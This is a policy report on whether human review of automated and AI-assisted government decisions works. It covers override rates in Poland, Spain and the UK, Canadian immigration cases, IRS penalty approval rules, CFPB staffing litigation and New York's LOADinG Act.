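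The Senate passed a bill to restore the override, though the Labor government voted against it. The bill would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments, Aged Care Insite reports. The minister, Sam Rae, promised a different form of human oversight for contested results (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). By August, Labor had moved to shut down debate on the bill, according to Aged Care Insite. The bill does not appear to have become law.

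### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal agencies that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. Before using a system, an agency answers a standard questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Human part in the decision | Expert review |
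|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | None required in each case | None required |
| II | Moderate impact, short-term and probably reversible | None required in each case | At least one expert or expert body |
| III | High impact, lasting and hard to reverse | A person takes part at set points and makes the final decision | At least one expert or expert body |
| IV | Very high impact, permanent | Same as Level III | At least two experts or expert bodies |

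The levels depend on impact rather than discretion alone. If Hale could quickly win back a benefit she had wrongly lost, the system that denied it might be at Level II. No officer would then have to see her claim, even though the rules leave room for judgment about irregular pay. If a decision could permanently deprive someone of a pension, a person would have to make the final decision, even if it involved only a simple calculation.

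Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the easiest of these rules to revoke, because it is a policy of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which has amended it several times without a vote in Parliament. Each agency also fills in the questionnaire that determines its own system's impact level, although it must publish the results. At the higher levels a person must make the final decision, but the directive doesn't set a minimum time for that decision or require that the person be able to make it without the software.

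Agencies can also automate only the favorable results. Immigration News Canada describes a model, disclosed in November 2025, that approves eligibility in routine applications to extend a study permit and leaves complex applications to officers. Extensions took an average of 162 days at the time. An automatic approval is unlikely to harm the applicant, and officers gain time for the complex applications. But an officer might be more suspicious of an application if she knows the model did not approve it.

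An agency may argue that a tool only supports its officers and needs less scrutiny. *Drawing the Line* (Bellissimo, 2026), a commentary by an immigration lawyer, criticizes the immigration department for presenting its systems this way. In *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026), Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors such tools, argues that sorting or summarizing files can amount to a recommendation if it leads the officer to a different result.

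### Immigration officers and their software

Most of the Canadian court cases concern Chinook, an Excel-based tool that immigration officers have used since 2018. It displays information from the case system in condensed form and helps officers prepare reasons. The department says Chinook contains no AI and does not recommend decisions. According to Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026), Canadian courts require an agency's decision to be justified, transparent and intelligible, and the Federal Court held in *Haghshenas* (2023) that using AI does not in itself make a decision unreasonable.

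Applicants who object to the software have mostly lost. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman argued that an officer had left the decision to the Chinook software, because he had refused her and her relatives quickly and for similar reasons. The court replied that the family had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court required "clear evidence" that the tool had made a decision unfair or unreasonable, according to Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*. Applicants seldom have such evidence, because only the department knows how it used the tool. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, expects this problem to dominate future cases.

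Applicants do better when they challenge the officer's reasons. In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer had refused an Iranian woman a study permit because he doubted that a Canadian management degree made sense for her career. She had explained in detail how the degree fit her education, work and business plans, and he had not responded to that evidence. The Federal Court found the refusal unreasonable, but it did not find that the Chinook tool had replaced the officer's discretion. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judge considered an officer's working notes "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to the quality of the reasons. He cautioned, however, that routinely deleting material the tool had produced might not be best practice.

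Canada's immigration department (IRCC) now sends some applicants the officer's notes with a refusal, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The notes can show that an officer ignored evidence, but they can't prove that the officer read it. A lawyer told Daily Hive about one refusal in which the reasons and the processing of the application had exactly the same timestamp.

A November 2026 ruling, *Horvath*, again shows that a court may not need to know whether a machine was involved. A refugee tribunal had stripped a man of his refugee status after quoting a nonexistent Federal Court statement that harassment is a serious crime. The judge sent the case back because the tribunal had relied on the "phantom" quotation to decide the main question in dispute. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that nobody raised AI in court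 and that the man's lawyer suspects simple carelessness. The board that runs the tribunal tells its members not to use AI to write decisions.

A Quebec court went further in 2026. It annulled a private arbitrator's ruling because he had not decided the case himself, as the parties had chosen him to do. He had let generative AI produce much of the ruling, including the invented articles and cases at the center of his legal analysis. The court also suggested that signs of AI use could justify making a decision-maker explain how he used it and hand over his prompts, according to Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up*. If courts applied this to agencies, applicants could obtain evidence that challengers in the United States usually can't get under *Morgan*. But invented citations revealed the arbitrator's AI use, and a better model might not have produced any.

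The Federal Court does not appear to have ruled on a case where an immigration officer relied on generative AI. One could arise from the refusal of Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University who applied for permanent residence. In February 2026, the department told her that her job duties did not match her claimed work experience. According to Powell (2026), it disclosed that it had used generative AI and said an officer had verified the output. But in the refusal, the department described her work as "wiring and assembling control circuits", according to a Toronto Star report that haroldbasset quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

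If Adé went to court, she probably would not have to prove what the AI did or how long the officer spent checking it, because the reasons plainly contradict her application. An applicant would find it harder to show that the officer had missed anything if the AI's summary of the file were plausible but left out the most important document.

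## When a human must approve, how often does that person change the result?

In most government systems with published figures, officials seldom change the computer's result. Polish job counselors changed less than 4% of results, possibly less than 1%, and Spanish police officers changed about 5%. A low rate does not prove that officials approve results without thinking, and agencies rarely publish the data that would show whether they do. A duty to approve can also give an agency a reason to leave people out of the decision. Under US tax law, a supervisor must approve many penalties that an employee proposes, but not one that a computer calculates without any employee's help.

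| System | What the person does | Override rate | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Counselor accepts or changes a category | 0.58% in 2015 data; under 4% in later research | 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, including the interview |
| VioGén, Spain | Police officer keeps or raises a risk level | About 5%, reported in 2022 and 2024 | No public figure |
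| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison staff confirm or change a risk level | 3.2%, reported in 2021 | No public figure |
| IPIC, United Kingdom | Immigration caseworker accepts or rejects a recommendation | No public figure | No public figure |

These override rates all date from before 2025 and are for formulas and statistical scores, not language models. As of early December 2026, none of the four governments appears to have published a newer rate.

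### Polish job centers

Between 2014 and 2019, job centers in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. People in the middle group could apply for the most help, such as training and subsidized jobs, while those in the lowest group could get almost none. The software scored the answers to 24 questions, eight taken from existing records and 16 entered by a counselor while interviewing the person. The counselor made the final choice of group, but had to justify it only if she departed from the software's advice, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*.

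In 2015 ministry data, counselors changed 0.58% of the results, or about one in 170, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, drawing on later research, put the share at "below 4 per cent". Yet 49.3% of counselors had changed a result at least once, so about half knew how to overrule the software but rarely did.

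Counselors had practical reasons not to change the software's result. Writing a justification took time, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counselor. The average interview that December left about 20 seconds for each of the counselor's 16 questions, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

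Counselors nevertheless had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they chose which answers to enter. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counselor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Staff in her office could also make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group, whatever the software calculated.

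A counselor who influenced the result by choosing which answers to tick did not have to overrule it afterward, so the statistics did not record her judgment. It was also hard to challenge, because the unemployed person could not see which answers she had ticked and had no right to appeal the result.

Staff who accepted a result did not necessarily trust it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job center staff called the profiling useless in their daily work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Many treated the computer's result as the final decision, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit the client.

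The counselors had reason to doubt the software. The law required help to fit each person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. It later quietly changed those targets to 70% and 15%. A counselor might therefore have interviewed someone carefully, concluded that he needed training, and found that the software had put him in the lowest group partly to meet a quota. This makes the low override rate more troubling, because the software was not designed to determine what help each person needed.

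*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, finds that policy, the organization, professional standards and the technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it. This explanation fits the Polish evidence better than one based only on people's tendency to trust computers, because even a skeptical counselor would have struggled to question many results in four-minute interviews.

The government dropped the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, had specified which personal data the job centers could use. Counselors approved nearly all of the system's results, but the Tribunal did not base its ruling on that.

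### When disagreement takes more work

The British immigration tool IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) also makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it, because officials have to explain only their rejections. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that the tool recommends the next action for staff to consider, so that they can spend less time searching for records and more on casework. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the status of EU citizens.

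Home Office officials accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that the department's other systems are up to date, according to a press report carried by Asian Lite (2024). The Home Office declined to comment on whether this encourages officials to accept. It said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh it on its merits.

Suppose a caseworker gets 80 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to explain a rejection. If she rejects eight, she spends 24 minutes on explanations she could have avoided by agreeing. Explanations can expose favoritism and help developers correct the tool. But if an agency asks for them only when staff disagree, a busy caseworker saves time by accepting a recommendation she doubts. Without figures on rejections, nobody outside the Home Office can tell how often this happens.

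### Police and prisons in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence, and the risk level determines what protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, and they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. That audit relied on limited data, as The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) points out, but Spanish officials later gave about the same figure.

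VioGén has underestimated the danger to some women. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and The New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk.

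It is harder to say how many of these women an attentive officer would have recognized as in danger. Eticas reports that 45% of cases get the lowest rating, and in a group that large, some killings will occur even if the system ranks risks fairly well. To judge the officers, researchers would need to know what each one had learned about the case before accepting the rating. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals who use VioGén and a Catalan prison tool to disregard their own judgment. The 95% figure is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it.

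Officers may also hesitate to raise a rating because protection costs money. Eticas claims that the system assigns only as many "extreme" ratings as the authorities can afford. If so, an officer who raised a rating would be asking for resources that her superiors might not have. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, but no override rate for it appears to be public.

The prison tool, RisCanvi, assesses everyone who enters a Catalan prison, and staff update the data every six months. A short version covers ten items, such as the prisoner's history of violence and age at first offense. Prisoners it rates as high risk then go through a longer version (El País, 2021). Staff can change the rating, and La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they did so in 3.2% of cases.

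Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports, citing government sources, that RisCanvi succeeds 75% to 80% of the time. If at least 20% of its ratings were therefore wrong, staff who changed 3.2% of ratings could have corrected at most 16% of the errors, even if every change was right. But the two figures come from different years, and some wrong predictions are unavoidable, because a prisoner may show every sign of being low-risk and still attack someone after release.

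### Two offices with the same override rate

An override rate can be a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. In an invented example, two benefits offices each use an AI tool to recommend decisions on 8,000 claims, and reviewers never change a correct result. The first office's tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and its reviewers catch 10% of the errors. The second office's tool is wrong in 0.625% of cases, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Reviewers in each office change 40 results, an override rate of 0.5%, but they miss 360 errors in the first office and 10 in the second.

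| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that remain | 360 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both offices could truthfully report that their staff changed 40 results, but the first office gets 36 times as many claims wrong, and its reviewers miss nine out of ten errors. A court applying the "draws strongly" test from *SCHUFA* would see the same rate of agreement in both offices.

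To tell the offices apart, someone has to measure the errors in the results that reviewers approved. An experienced officer could take a random sample of 400 approved claims from each office and decide them again without seeing the AI's recommendation. She would find about 18 errors in the first office's sample and probably none or one in the second's. The first office could then estimate that its reviewers had missed about 360 errors and caught 40, or 10% of the total. The second office would need a larger sample for a precise figure because errors there are rare.

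The officer would sometimes need information that isn't in the file. In Ruth Hale's case, the officer might confirm the wrongful denial unless she called Hale to ask about the unusual week.

She should also check the claims that reviewers changed, because a change can be a mistake. Suppose that in the first office only 20 of the 40 changes corrected an error, and the other 20 made a correct result wrong. The override rate would still be 0.5%, but the office would end up with 400 wrong results, as many as the tool would have produced alone.

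Review times can help interpret the override rate. An officer who approves a long file within seconds has not read it, but a file kept open for ten minutes may not have been read either. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organizations should continuously assess whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could make matters worse for the people affected. Of the four systems above, only the Polish one has public figures for both overrides and review time, and these don't show how many errors the counselors missed.

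### Can officials catch the computer's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. In his view, such policies make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility by blaming the official who approved the result. He would shift the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions.

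His point about blame fits Hale's case, where the officer who signed would be easier to fault than the office that set her workload. His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is harder to accept in full, because experiments have had mixed results.

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using evaluations from either an algorithm or human experts, along with other evidence that contradicted the evaluations. In all three, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the experts. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the experts. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat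 and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

These results count against the idea that officials trust computers more than people, but they don't show that officials review advice independently. An official who approves every recommendation trusts computers and colleagues equally but never changes a result. The value of a law requiring human approval depends on whether the reviewer can recognize bad advice.

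The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a fair AI system and others from one that discriminated. Participants were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They worked in human resources and banking rather than in government, so the result may not apply to a benefits office. But in any setting, a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time will find it hard to notice discrimination, because it often shows only when someone compares many results.

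Dutch police officers were more selective in an experiment that Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen published in 2023. A mock system recommended where to search for a suspect or what to do next, and the officers tended to follow it when it agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the advice did not affect their trust. Officers who decide this way might reject good recommendations as well as bad ones when the advice seems wrong to them.

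Advice from an algorithm can also improve decisions. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), participants predicted whether people released from prison would commit another crime within two years. Their predictions became more accurate when they had help from a version of RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool. The participants included members of the public, students, data scientists and professionals who used RisCanvi at work. This result supports giving officials good tools, but it doesn't show how well they would notice when a tool had gone wrong.

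Some of the best evidence that officials can reject wrong recommendations comes from real work rather than an experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a computer's risk score before they decide whether to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated what the scores should have been and reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

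Allegheny's staff also disagreed with the tool much more often than the Polish counselors did. The Associated Press reported in 2022, citing other researchers, that the staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, and many had long experience with such calls. The Polish counselors also held interviews, but these lasted a few minutes and mostly served to fill in the software's form.

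Green's conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that no official can oversee an algorithm. Allegheny's staff did so in some cases because they knew the work and had their own information. If an agency replaced them with people who saw only the score, a human would still review each case but probably couldn't spot a faulty score. The experiments also don't show how reviewers change over the years. Participants typically decide a handful of cases, while an official might approve thousands of correct recommendations before seeing a wrong one.

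### Tax penalties and the missing human

The United States has required human approval of many tax penalties since 1998. Congress was concerned that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) employees were threatening people with penalties to make them settle. Section 6751(b) of the tax code therefore prohibits a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved" it in writing. The section exempts some common penalties, such as those for filing late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

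Few taxpayers relied on this rule until 2017, when a federal appeals court threw out a penalty in *Chai v. Commissioner* because the IRS had not shown that a supervisor approved it in time. Taxpayers then began to challenge penalties because approvals were missing or late, sometimes with millions of dollars at stake.

The courts have been much stricter about a supervisor's signature on an IRS penalty than about the review behind it. In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), the Tax Court said that an approval form does not have to show how thoroughly the supervisor reviewed the case. In *LakePoint Land II v. Commissioner* (2023), it sanctioned the IRS over an approval form that a supervisor had backdated. A supervisor who signs on time can thus satisfy the law after only a glance at the case, and careful review does not excuse a late signature.

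In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court held that a penalty needed no supervisor's approval because IRS software had calculated it without an employee's involvement. A married couple had claimed a large deduction with no basis in law. The software selected their return, calculated the extra tax and added a 20% penalty for substantially understating their tax. It sent them a letter and, when they did not reply, produced the formal notice that they owed the money.

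The ruling makes sense for that penalty, which depends mainly on arithmetic. A supervisor could do little more than check the calculation. For an individual, the penalty generally applies if the understatement is more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax. Someone who reported $20,000 in tax but should have reported $30,000 has understated it by $10,000 and faces a $2,000 penalty.

The law excuses taxpayers who had reasonable cause for a mistake and acted in good faith, but software that only compares numbers cannot check for either, so the taxpayer has to reply and explain. Someone who has moved, is ill or does not understand the letter may get the penalty without anyone asking why the return was wrong.

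Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 keep this distinction. A penalty counts as automatically calculated if an IRS computer program proposes it without human involvement. But a supervisor must approve the penalty if the taxpayer disputes it or the underlying tax and an employee considers the response before the IRS imposes the penalty or issues the formal notice. The regulations also let supervisors approve many penalties later than the Tax Court had allowed, which weakens the protection against employees threatening taxpayers with unapproved penalties.

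The IRS can therefore avoid the approval requirement by leaving employees out of the decision. If an employee reviews the return and proposes a penalty, a supervisor must also spend time approving it, and the IRS may lose the penalty if the approval comes late. If software proposes the same penalty and the taxpayer does not respond, the IRS needs neither person. This gives the IRS an incentive to automate penalties, although the requirement was meant to add a second person to the decision.

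It is unclear how strongly this affects what the IRS does. Automatic letters would save a lot of work even if every penalty needed a signature, and the exemption is older than the AI now in use. The IRS also does not appear to publish how often supervisors reject a penalty, so nobody can compare the value of their review with its cost.

The exemption could matter more if AI is used to make judgments as well as calculations. The tax code also penalizes negligence, which means failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the law. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent official within the IRS, has urged Congress to require an employee to determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor to approve it, arguing that a computer cannot assess how careful someone was. An AI system could now analyze a taxpayer's records, classify her as careless and propose the penalty. She could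 argue that the system had judged her conduct rather than "calculated" anything. The IRS could answer that, under its regulations, the exemption depends only on whether a human took part. No court appears to have decided the question.

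## Does any law make agencies keep staff who can do the work without AI?

No general US law requires agencies to keep staff who can do the work without AI. Federal procurement policy comes closest, because it reserves some work for government employees and calls for agencies to keep enough expertise to control their contractors. But it was written with human contractors in mind, not software, and members of the public can't sue to enforce it. A court has stopped one federal agency from firing most of its staff, though only while a lawsuit continues. New York bars the use of AI to take over work that public employees already do, which protects their jobs and may protect their skills as a side effect.

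### A human step and the ability to do the work

Suppose the office that handled Ruth Hale's claim has 30 officers who can all calculate a benefit from pay slips. It buys an AI system, and state law still requires an authorized officer to approve every decision. Approving takes less time than calculating, so the office doesn't replace people who leave. Ten years later it has 12 officers, and only two have ever calculated a benefit themselves.

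An officer still approves every claim, but the office can't go back to doing the work by hand if the supplier triples its price. If an update makes the system count one-off pay wrongly, ten of the 12 officers will have trouble noticing.

An agency's ability to do its work without AI depends on how many people it employs, what they know and how often they practice. Rules that require competent staff come closer to protecting that ability than a rule that requires human approval. But Article 26 of the EU AI Act and the operator training in M-25-21 are mainly about supervising the AI system, and an officer could learn to do that without learning to calculate a benefit.

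In at least one field, Congress requires an agency to keep its own staff able to do the work. The Defense Department must maintain a "core logistics capability" for repairing weapons and equipment, with government staff in government-owned facilities. It must give those staff enough work in peacetime to stay technically competent, and each military department may generally spend no more than half of its depot maintenance money on contractors. A benefits office would most need a rule requiring enough regular work, since people lose skills they don't use. No comparable federal law appears to cover benefits offices or safety regulators.

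### Work reserved for government employees

Federal agencies may not contract out "inherently governmental" functions. A 1998 law defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. They include using discretion in applying the government's authority and making value judgments on its behalf. For example, a contractor may research train brakes and suggest wording for a rule, but an official must decide what the rule requires.

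OMB's procurement office explained the ban in Policy Letter 11-01 in 2011, when the government worried that it relied too heavily on contractors. Under the letter, a contractor's work can break the ban even if an official makes the final decision. This happens if the contractor does so much, or delivers something so close to the finished product, that it effectively preempts the official's judgment. If a consulting firm wrote the whole brake rule, along with the reasons for it and the answers to comments, and an official signed after a quick read, the Transportation Department would probably violate the policy.

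The letter also covers "critical" functions, which an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of it. Contractors may perform some of these, but the agency must have enough employees with the training and experience to understand what it needs, weigh alternatives and manage the contractor's work. The agency must also be able to keep operating if the contractor fails.

This is the closest thing in federal policy to a general duty to keep expertise, but it has two large gaps. An agency may plan to replace a failed contractor with another contractor, so it doesn't have to be able to do the work itself. The letter also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a safety group, for example, could not use it to sue a department that had let its last brake engineer go.

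The recent rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchases, kept both the ban and the letter. President Trump ordered the rewrite in April 2025. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (Koses, 2025), a memo to contracting staff at the General Services Administration, lists Policy Letter 11-01 among the requirements that the new text retains. The new text also keeps the section on inherently governmental functions, mostly with plainer wording. It took effect at that agency in November 2025. It dropped the rules for competitions between contractors and government employees over who should do a job, but Koses notes that Congress has blocked those competitions since 2008.

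### Does the ban cover software?

The FAR's section on inherently governmental functions applies to contracts for services. A contract with a company to staff a claims office is clearly for a service, while a program that the agency buys and runs on its own computers is closer to a product. Much AI falls in between, because the agency pays for access to a model on the supplier's servers.

A challenger could argue that the label doesn't matter, because government employees must perform these functions and a program is not an employee. The agency would answer that its employees do perform them, using software. No court appears to have decided who is right.

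The letter's warning about nearly finished work fits AI better than the definition does. An official who receives a complete draft rule has little left to decide, whether consultants or a language model wrote it. But if a department employee typed the prompts, the department could say that no contractor had written anything. OMB could close this gap by applying the same test to AI output.

Procurement law creates another problem when an agency buys AI from a private company. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* raises the concern that government purchasing favors quick commercial deals, often without a thorough check of how a product works, while the APA requires agencies to explain their reasoning. Buying AI this way makes it harder to answer Salem's objection that an agency can't know which factors a model considered.

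The commentary's example is SweetREX, the deregulation tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini. According to the commentary, DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and reportedly to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Public Citizen could not confirm any use. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the model, so they, like the Polish job counselors, could save time by agreeing. The arrangement also depended on staff who knew the housing rules well enough to object.

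The criticism is a good argument for contracts that give agencies more information about the models they buy, but that information wouldn't help an agency with no staff left who could interpret it.

### Can a court order an agency to keep its staff?

Congress often tells an agency what to do but seldom how many people to employ. Under the APA, a court can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to let judges supervise how well agencies carry out broad duties. People who challenge layoffs therefore do best when they point to a particular service that will stop.

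In *Wiley v. Kennedy*, a coal miner challenged layoffs at the federal health department. Federal law entitles miners to screening for black lung disease, and those who have it can move to a less dusty job. The department moved to lay off the specialists who ran the program. In May 2025, Irene Berger, a federal judge in West Virginia, ordered the department to restore their division. She could tie the order to the specific duty to screen miners because the department had nobody else ready to do it.

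The largest test concerns the CFPB, which supervises banks and other lenders. Congress requires it to run a complaint hotline and database and to respond to consumers. In early 2025, the Trump administration halted much of its work and prepared to dismiss almost all its staff. Employee organizations, consumer groups and the widower of a student loan borrower sued in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*. On March 28, Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked mass layoffs. She found that the administration probably had no power to eliminate an agency that Congress requires to exist.

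It is hard for a court to protect only the staff that an agency needs. The next month, the D.C. Circuit allowed the CFPB to dismiss employees if it determined, after a "particularized assessment," that they were unnecessary to its legal duties. Within a week, the bureau sent layoff notices to nearly 1,500 people. The court then restored the full block on layoffs to avoid a side dispute about what the assessment required and whether judges could review it.

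In August 2025, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. The majority held that claims about lost jobs belong in the separate review system for federal employees, and that the other plaintiffs had no valid way to sue. The full court threw out that decision in December and agreed to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump’s Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025).

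The bureau adopted a less drastic plan in March 2026, a month after the full court heard arguments. The plan appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal* (2026).

| Part of the CFPB | Authorized positions, 2025 | Employees, 2026 | Employees to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of lenders | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Consumer complaints | 136 | 116 | 81 |
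| Research, monitoring and regulations | 228 | 142 | 125 |
| Whole bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

The cuts are mainly due to the administration's priorities and a smaller budget, since Congress had nearly halved the limit on the bureau's funding. But for complaints, the plan also relies on automation. It describes complaint handling as largely automated and forecasts that new tools to screen out fraudulent and duplicate complaints will save more staff time.

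The same plan calls the routing, monitoring and investigation of complaints inherently governmental, and says that federal employees must therefore do this work. In effect, the bureau treats the ban as a reason to avoid hiring contractors, but not to limit software. The plan would also remove 12 positions, some of which may already be vacant, from teams that check the quality of the complaint work. Fewer people would then be available to notice if the new tools discarded genuine complaints.

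The full D.C. Circuit did not let the bureau carry out the plan. On June 19, 2026, it sent the case back so that Jackson could decide whether the plan and other developments justified changing her order, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). It kept the appeal open and did not decide the main question of how far the executive can shrink an agency without Congress.

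Jackson has not ruled on the plan either. On July 10, she agreed to a request from the government and the union to wait until Brian Johnson, the president's nominee to lead the bureau, could decide whether he wanted the plan. Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until 60 days after his confirmation or until January 3, 2027, whichever comes first. Her 2025 order remains in force in the meantime. A Senate committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 on September 17, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026), but the full Senate does not appear to have voted as of early December.

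So courts can temporarily protect an agency's staff, at least when losing them would stop the agency from doing what Congress requires. It is unclear whether the CFPB ruling will last. In July 2025, the Supreme Court let the Education Department lay off nearly 1,400 people while a similar lawsuit continued, and gave no reasons.

A court order against layoffs also can't make experts stay. The CFPB has hundreds fewer employees than authorized positions, even though a court order has barred layoffs there for most of the time since March 2025. The agency plans to call staff back to the office after closing its regional offices, which would force some of them to move to Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026) suggests that this could have the same effect as a layoff.

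Even a complete victory for the union might do little to stop gradual automation. The plaintiffs argue that the bureau needs enough people to perform its legal duties. If AI could answer consumers' complaints on time, the bureau could argue that it needed fewer people. The statute requires a response to consumers but mostly lets the director decide how many people to employ.

### New York's limits on replacing workers

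New York took a more direct approach with the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, the original act required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems for certain functions. It also protected employees and required assessments of the systems' effects.

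Two months later, before the act's main provisions took effect, the legislature removed its human review and assessment requirements but kept most of the job protections. An expansion in December 2025 brought back the assessments and some human review, and another amendment removed them again in February 2026. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* traces these changes and notes that neither version of the human review rule bound an agency.

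| Provision | Act signed in December 2024 | After the February 2025 amendment | After the February 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human review | Required for certain uses | Removed | None |
| Impact assessments | Required | Removed | None |
| Ban on AI displacing employees | State agencies | Kept | Extended to local governments, schools and public universities |
| Ban on moving existing duties to AI | State agencies | Kept | Extended in the same way |
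| Ban on moving future duties to AI | State agencies | Removed | None |
| Expiry of the job protections | None | July 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 |

Under the current text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, the use of AI may not cause employees to lose their positions or reduce their wages or non-overtime hours. It also may not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions" from employees to an AI system, even if nobody loses a job.

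If Hale had applied in New York, the office could not have given AI the task of calculating incomes and left the officer who already did it only to approve the results. The ban could therefore preserve more expertise than a human review requirement, because the officer keeps practicing. But it does not require the officer to be good at the work or the office to hire someone when she retires.

The law also has gaps that an agency could use. It covers only AI systems that directly affect the public, and it excludes basic automation and systems that follow fixed rules, so a conventional program could add up Hale's pay. An AI assistant that drafts a denial for an officer to approve might also fall outside the law, because the officer formally makes the decision. Since the 2025 amendment, an agency that starts a new benefit program can give the work to AI from the beginning.

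The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, expects agencies to be more cautious than this. No court has interpreted terms such as "displacement", and a union could file a complaint against an agency that misreads them. Agencies may therefore avoid AI in most casework, even where it would make the service faster or cheaper. The institute cites a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants reported that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. The institute had found no formal disputes under the law, so its prediction is still mostly untested.

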